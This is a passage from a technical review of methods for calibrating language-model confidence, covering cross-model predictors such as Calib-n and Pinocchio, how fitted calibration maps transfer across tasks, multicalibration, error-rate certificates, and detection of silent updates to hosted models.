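If a model always gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, asking it again won't expose the error, but asking other models might. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) presents Calib-n, which trains a small language model to take n models' answers to the same question and output a confidence for each. A judge model provides the training labels by marking each answer right or wrong.

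Xia and colleagues tested 12 open-weight models in two groups, seven small and five large. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. One set of results for Llama 3 (70B), with an ordinary prompt, was:

| Score | ECE | Brier | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's text | 0.458 | 0.426 | 0.747 |
| APRICOT | 0.111 | 0.239 | 0.635 |
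| Predictor given only Llama 3's answer | 0.066 | 0.225 | 0.641 |
| Calib-n, given all five answers | 0.040 | 0.215 | 0.670 |
| Calib-n followed by Platt scaling | 0.179 | 0.256 | 0.670 |

The other models' answers improved both calibration and discrimination. Llama 3's own probability was very badly calibrated but ranked its answers best. With examples in the prompt, the area under the curve for Llama 3's probability fell to 0.532, while Calib-n's rose to 0.730. Over all models, datasets and prompts, the predictor that won the most comparisons was given only one model's answer. Xia and colleagues trained it with focal loss, which gives extra weight to badly predicted examples. Consulting several models therefore does not consistently help.

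The increase in ECE after Platt scaling is suspicious. The Brier score of 0.256 is worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, and Platt scaling can produce that constant by setting both its parameters to zero. Probably either the fit failed or the calibration data differed from the test data.

### A single predictor for several commercial models

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained one predictor on the answers of seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. They started from an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that accepts text and images. Its input is the question, the answer, and the names of the benchmark and the original model. It outputs one of two tokens, and their logits give the confidence. Results on 1,953 new answers from 20 benchmarks were:

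| Score | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.231 | 0.009 |
| Language model used as a judge | 0.532 | 0.257 | 0.110 |
| Pinocchio | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Isotonic regression made stated confidence almost perfectly calibrated, but Pinocchio had a much better Brier score because it separated right answers from wrong ones. On four open-weight models that were not in the training data, Platt scaling with 100 labelled answers cut Pinocchio's average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076, and isotonic regression cut it to 0.058.

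When Hayes and colleagues had the predictor write its confidence as a number, rather than reading the confidence from its logits, AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.749 on a separate set of answers.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

Recognising hard questions is useful in itself. In the earlier example of 600 answers with a stated confidence of 0.95, a second model that recognised only difficulty could pick out the 400 reliable ones. But it would give the other 200 answers the same confidence of 0.65, although 130 of them are right and 70 are wrong.

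Pinocchio's AUROC also depends partly on differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The original models' accuracy ranged from 17% to 88% across benchmarks. Based on the published accuracies, using each benchmark's overall accuracy as the confidence score for all its answers would give an AUROC of about 0.75, even though this ignores the individual questions and answers. Within single benchmarks, Pinocchio's AUROC averaged 0.793. It was 0.958 on the best one but only 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

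To hold difficulty constant, Hayes and colleagues used 397 questions that some of the original models answered correctly and others did not. Among answers to the same question, Pinocchio scored a right answer higher than a wrong one 73% of the time. A predictor that ignored the answers would reach 50%, so Pinocchio uses the content of the answers.

It is less clear what Pinocchio detects. Adding or removing words such as "maybe" changed its AUROC by less than 0.02. Its AUROC for finding the wrong steps in written reasoning was only 0.53, which suggests that it doesn't work through the problem. It also receives at most 800 characters of each answer, so it can miss an error near the end of a long one.

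The methods differ in cost and in the errors they are likely to miss:

| Method | Labelled answers for training | Requests per new question | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed probabilities | none | 1, plus a run of the second model | errors on questions the second model finds easy |
| APRICOT | about 12,000 | 1 | errors on topics the model usually gets right |
| Logistic regression on repeated answers | 250 to 1,000 | about 25 | errors the model repeats |
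| Classifier with similar questions | a labelled evaluation set | as many as the input scores need | errors on familiar topics that the input scores also miss |
| Calib-n | about 2,000 questions, marked for each model | 1 to each of n models | errors the models share |
| Pinocchio | about 32,000 already used, and ideally 100 new ones | 1 | errors on specialised questions |

### Whose confidence is it?

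A trained predictor estimates whether the original model's answer is right, and a borrowed probability is another model's confidence in its own answer, so none of the methods in this section measures the original model's confidence. Suppose the original model answers "Canberra" in 60% of attempts and "Sydney" in 40%. Its confidence in Canberra, measured by agreement, is 0.60, while a second model might give Canberra 0.97. Both scores can be calibrated even though they differ on this answer, because calibration is a property of groups of answers.

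A user who wants to know which answers to accept has no reason to care where the number comes from. The difference matters in other situations:

- An interface that reports "the model is 97% sure" would be false if the number came from a judge.
- A researcher who wants to know whether a model recognises its own limits can't learn this from a judge's score.
- A model that must decide whether to look something up before answering needs an estimate before the answer exists, and most of these predictors require the answer.
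- A low score may reflect the judge's ignorance. If the original model is much stronger than the judge, its correct answers to hard questions may look doubtful.

A model's assessment of its own ability may contain little information specific to that model. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. Each model's self-assessment matched another model's performance about as well as its own. The models gave yes-or-no judgements about their ability to answer, so the result may not apply to confidence in a particular answer.

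A model can also be biased towards its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answers as either the assistant's or the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0% when the user supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the assistant did. A developer without a second model can therefore try showing the original model its answer as if a user had written it, then fit a calibration map to its stated confidence.

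## Whether a fitted calibration holds on new tasks and model versions

A calibration map stays accurate on new answers only if answers with a given score are right as often as they were in the calibration set. The mix of scores can change without making the map less accurate at each score. In the earlier example, a table replaced a stated confidence of 0.95 with 0.85. The table stays correct if the model states 0.95 less often on a new task, as long as it is still right on 85% of those answers. If the questions get harder and the model is right on only 60% of the answers where it states 0.95, the corrected confidence is too high by 0.25.

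### What a developer can learn without labels

A model's accuracy at a given stated confidence can change while the stated confidences look the same, so a developer cannot rule out such a change without new labels. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with two imaginary tasks. A model states the same confidence for every answer on both tasks, but is right 25% of the time on one and 75% on the other. The unlabelled answers look identical, so any procedure that uses only those answers must give the same corrected confidence for both tasks, and it will be off by at least 0.25 on one of them.

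Checking overall accuracy can also miss a loss of calibration. Suppose a calibrated model gives half its answers a confidence of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If the two groups swapped accuracies on a new task, overall accuracy would still be 50%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) would rise from 0 to 0.50.

One remedy, importance weighting, gives more weight to the calibration examples that look most like the new inputs. It works if similar inputs have the same chance of a right answer on both tasks and the inputs overlap. Afrin and Shihab tried it on eight language tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarization. The questions differed so much that a simple program could usually identify the task from the text without error. Because the inputs did not overlap, weighting did not change the average Brier score.

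### Image classifiers under shift

Researchers first measured the problem on image classifiers. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, fitted a temperature on ordinary images and then tested it on images altered in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on advertisements, after replacing some of its input values with random ones. These are ECEs across the altered versions:

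| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Average of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Advertisements, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

On images, the old temperature still helped, but much less as the images were altered more heavily. On advertisements, it was worse than no correction. The average of ten separately trained networks stayed better calibrated on images, probably because the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which lowers the average confidence.

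A calibration set that mixes several kinds of data does not solve the problem by itself. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to a mixture of 76 versions of ImageNet. Calibration looked good on the mixture but was much worse on individual versions. Their alternative has three steps:

1. Fit a separate temperature for each kind of data, or domain.
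2. Fit a linear regression that predicts an example's domain temperature from the network's internal features.
3. For a new input, use the temperature that the regression predicts.

On microscope images of cells, where each experiment was a domain, the method lowered one network's average ECE to 3.1%, compared with 9.4% for a single temperature. On experiments that had not contributed calibration data, it lowered ECE from 11.8% to 5.1%. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. The method needs the network's features and logits. A developer who receives only text could try using a separate embedding model in place of the features and the model's stated confidence in place of the logits, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

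### Temperatures and thresholds on a new language task

Calibrations fitted to stated confidences also transfer poorly between tasks. Shen found that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the school science questions of ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. A temperature of 0.97 leaves a stated confidence of 0.95 almost unchanged, while 8.94 lowers it to 0.58.

Shen also tested how widely a temperature can be shared, using the 14 combinations of model and test where temperature scaling had not reached its search limit. A single temperature for all 14 gave a mean ECE of 0.157, one for each test gave 0.155, and one for each combination gave 0.072. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error. However, the comparison doesn't include one temperature for each model shared across tests, so it shows only that the combination of model and test matters.

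Thresholds did not transfer reliably either. For five models, Shen took the threshold that met a 20% error limit on ARC and applied it to TruthfulQA. Every model exceeded the limit, by between 1.3 and 30.6 percentage points. The worst was Gemma3-4B, whose threshold accepted only 14% of the answers, half of which were wrong. Qwen2.5-7B was right on 88% of the ARC questions, so its threshold could meet the limit there while excluding few or no answers. On TruthfulQA, that threshold accepted nearly every answer, and about 31% of the accepted answers were wrong.

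Gemma3-12B's excess fell from 12.6 points to 0.9 when a temperature was fitted for each test before the threshold was carried over. Even with this step, Llama3.1-8B's excess stayed near 30 points because its stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Sixteen labels from the new task

A small number of new labels can be worth more than a map borrowed from another task. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, eight open-weight models stated the probability that another model's answer was right. The researchers fitted each map on 24 labelled answers from one task and applied it to another, which gave 448 combinations. For comparison, they fitted maps on 16 answers from the new task:

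| Map | Labels from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Combinations made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one other task | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| One temperature from the seven other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature from the new task | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling from the new task | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling is usually the safer choice for stated confidences within a task, but here it transferred worse than temperature scaling, probably because its offset partly reflects the model's accuracy on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was below 0.01, so every answer received a confidence roughly equal to that accuracy. A larger calibration set would make such fits rarer, but the offset would still reflect the old task.

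The Brier score averaged 0.414 before correction. A temperature fitted elsewhere lowered it to about 0.267, and a newly fitted one lowered it to about 0.243. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, which is better than the first and nearly as good as the second. Most of the benefit therefore came from making very overconfident models less confident, which helps on almost any task.

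Calibration fitted on another task can do more harm when a model's stated confidences are better to begin with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an uncorrected Brier score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened the score by 0.052, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task improved the score by 0.052. This part of the study covered only one commercial model and 24 test answers per task.

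A fitted calibration can also work less well when the text changes but the task stays the same. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) fitted histogram binning on ordinary text and then converted the same text to capital letters. The model's accuracy fell from 68% to 50% and its average ECE rose from 0.170 to 0.260. The old map reduced the ECE to 0.169, and a map fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 0.116, so the old map achieved 63% of the improvement that refitting did.

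### Calibration within groups

A map can be calibrated on average and wrong for every group of users. Suppose a model states the same confidence for all its answers, and the questions divide equally among four kinds, with these accuracies:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 90% | 80% |
| Medicine | 80% | 70% |

Accuracy is 80% overall, so a corrected confidence of 0.80 is calibrated overall. But 0.80 is too low for law, where accuracy is 85%, and too high for medicine, where accuracy is 75%. Fitting a separate calibration map for each subject fixes this, but English law answers still get a confidence of 0.85, although 90% of them are right.

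Multicalibration requires calibration within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. For each group G and each confidence p,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ x \in G) = p$$

A common procedure starts from any calibration map and looks for a group and a confidence level where accuracy differs from confidence. It sets the confidence of those answers to their observed accuracy and repeats until no large gap remains. In the example, it could first set confidence to 0.85 for law and 0.75 for medicine. It would then find that English answers at 0.85 are 90% accurate and raise their confidence to 0.90. Correcting a share w of all answers by a gap d lowers the Brier score on the calibration set by $wd^2$. The score cannot fall below 0, so the procedure must stop.

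In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used multicalibration for scores that predict whether a language model's answer contains a fabrication. They note that fitting a separate map to each group does not work when an input belongs to several groups. Splitting the data into every combination of attributes would remove the overlap but leave most combinations with hardly any labels, since ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations.

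Multicalibration suits text-only services because the groups can be based on the question's topic, language or length. It can also improve discrimination because it uses information that is not in the score. In the example, it replaces one stated value with three corrected ones.

Group confidences also remain correct when the mix of questions changes, as long as accuracy within each group stays the same. If medicine grows from half of the questions to 90%, with the languages still evenly split, overall accuracy falls to 76%, and a constant confidence of 0.80 is too high. Group confidences offer no protection if the questions within a group become harder or a new group appears.

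### What 200 labels can certify

Some developers need more than an estimate of the error rate. Shen's certificate gives an upper limit on the error rate of accepted answers, using a method that Clopper and Pearson devised for proportions. Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled answers, of which k are wrong. The limit u is the error rate at which k or fewer mistakes would have probability δ:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}u^j(1-u)^{n-j} = \delta$$

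With δ = 0.05, the true error rate is below u with at least 95% confidence. If a threshold accepts 50 answers and none is wrong, the equation becomes $(1-u)^{50} = 0.05$, so u is 5.8%.

This limit holds only for a threshold chosen in advance. A developer who tries 20 thresholds and keeps the best one has 20 chances of being misled by luck. Shen therefore divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, δ becomes 0.0025, and the limit for 50 answers without a mistake rises to 11.3%.

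The correction leaves little room for errors when there are only 200 labels. Even if a threshold accepts all 200 answers, a certificate allows at most this many mistakes:

| Error limit | One threshold | Twenty thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 (15%) | 24 (12%) |
| 10% | 12 (6%) | 8 (4%) |

Shen's models stated about 20 distinct confidences on average, so the last column is a fair guide to the results. The most accurate of the 22 combinations, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, had an error rate of 8.2%. At that rate it would make about 16 mistakes in 200 answers, twice the number allowed for a certificate at the 10% limit. None of the combinations obtained that certificate, and Qwen2.5-14B on ARC would need roughly 2,200 labels for an even chance of getting it.

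At an error limit of 20%, three combinations of model and dataset qualified. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of the ARC questions and 43.6% of the TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of the ARC questions. Their error rates on the test questions were between 8% and 14%. Most of the other combinations could not qualify, because the models were wrong on more than 20% of the questions and their stated confidence could not be used to pick out a much more accurate subset.

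The certificate assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. It does not apply to a new task or to a model that the provider has changed.

### When a hosted model changes

A developer who runs an open-weight model can keep the same file for years, but the provider of a hosted model can replace it or change the instructions and filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call a change silent if it affects users but the provider does not disclose it. Of the nine providers they examined, five documented fixed versions that developers can request by name. Only two published a list of which fixed version each general name currently stands for, and none gave outsiders a way to verify which model was running. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months.

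Stated confidence can change after an update. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, put the same questions to several chatbots twice a day for 30 days and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. When Mistral moved the account to a new interface, average confidence in judgements of presidential actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 and stayed low. Claude Opus 5's confidence was about half a point lower on five days in September and then returned to normal. Anthropic had documented no change that would explain the drop. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study could not measure whether calibration improved or worsened. It also used consumer chatbots, which may change more often than developer services.

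Updates also change accuracy, and the average change can hide new errors on individual questions. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates of open-weight models. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, changed by −0.6 to +14.2 percentage points. Each update also introduced 217 to 365 errors on questions the older version had answered correctly.

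An update to a second model that scores the answers can be just as disruptive. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several models grade research proposals, and they distinguish three kinds of change:

- **A shift of the whole scale.** GPT-5.5 graded more strictly than GPT-5.4, by 0.73 standard deviations on the larger set of proposals. An increasing map fitted on 48 proposals reduced disagreements about which ones passed from 33% to 19%.
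- **A new order.** Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. No function of the old score can reproduce the new ranking.
- **A loss of distinct values.** Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific assessment of each one.

Zhang and Yang wanted to reproduce one model version's scores from another's. A developer who wants the probability that an answer is right can restore calibration after any of these changes by fitting a new map. If the score has become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, the new map won't fix that.

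The developer's own changes, such as a new prompt, can have similar effects. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence depends less on how the prompt asks for it. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two similar wordings on 100 questions, and the confidences correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Even with a high correlation, the whole scale could shift, which would make an old calibration map wrong. Reasoning settings may matter less. In Vasilyev's study, raising the effort setting of Claude Opus 5 from High to Max lowered average confidence only from 3.18 to 3.06 in the last three weeks.

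### Noticing a change

Token log-probabilities are a sensitive way to detect model updates. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) showed that the log-probabilities of a one-token reply to a one-token prompt can reveal a single step of additional training. For services that return only text, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) finds prompts where the model is almost equally likely to begin its reply with either of two tokens, then checks regularly whether the balance has shifted. This costs a thirtieth as much as the next-cheapest text-only method. It is most sensitive at a low sampling temperature, but several of the newest services no longer let users set the temperature.

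These methods show that something has changed, but not whether the calibration map still works. To check the map, a developer can resend a fixed set of labelled questions at regular intervals. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested a similar check on models that grade essays. All five version changes shifted the grades, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Regrading the same 20 essays was enough to detect four of the shifts, but detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. One of the models also became unavailable during the study, so even a developer who always requests a fixed version will eventually need a new map.

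A fixed set of questions cannot show that users have started asking different ones, so the developer has to label a random sample of recent answers and compare their accuracy with the corrected confidences.
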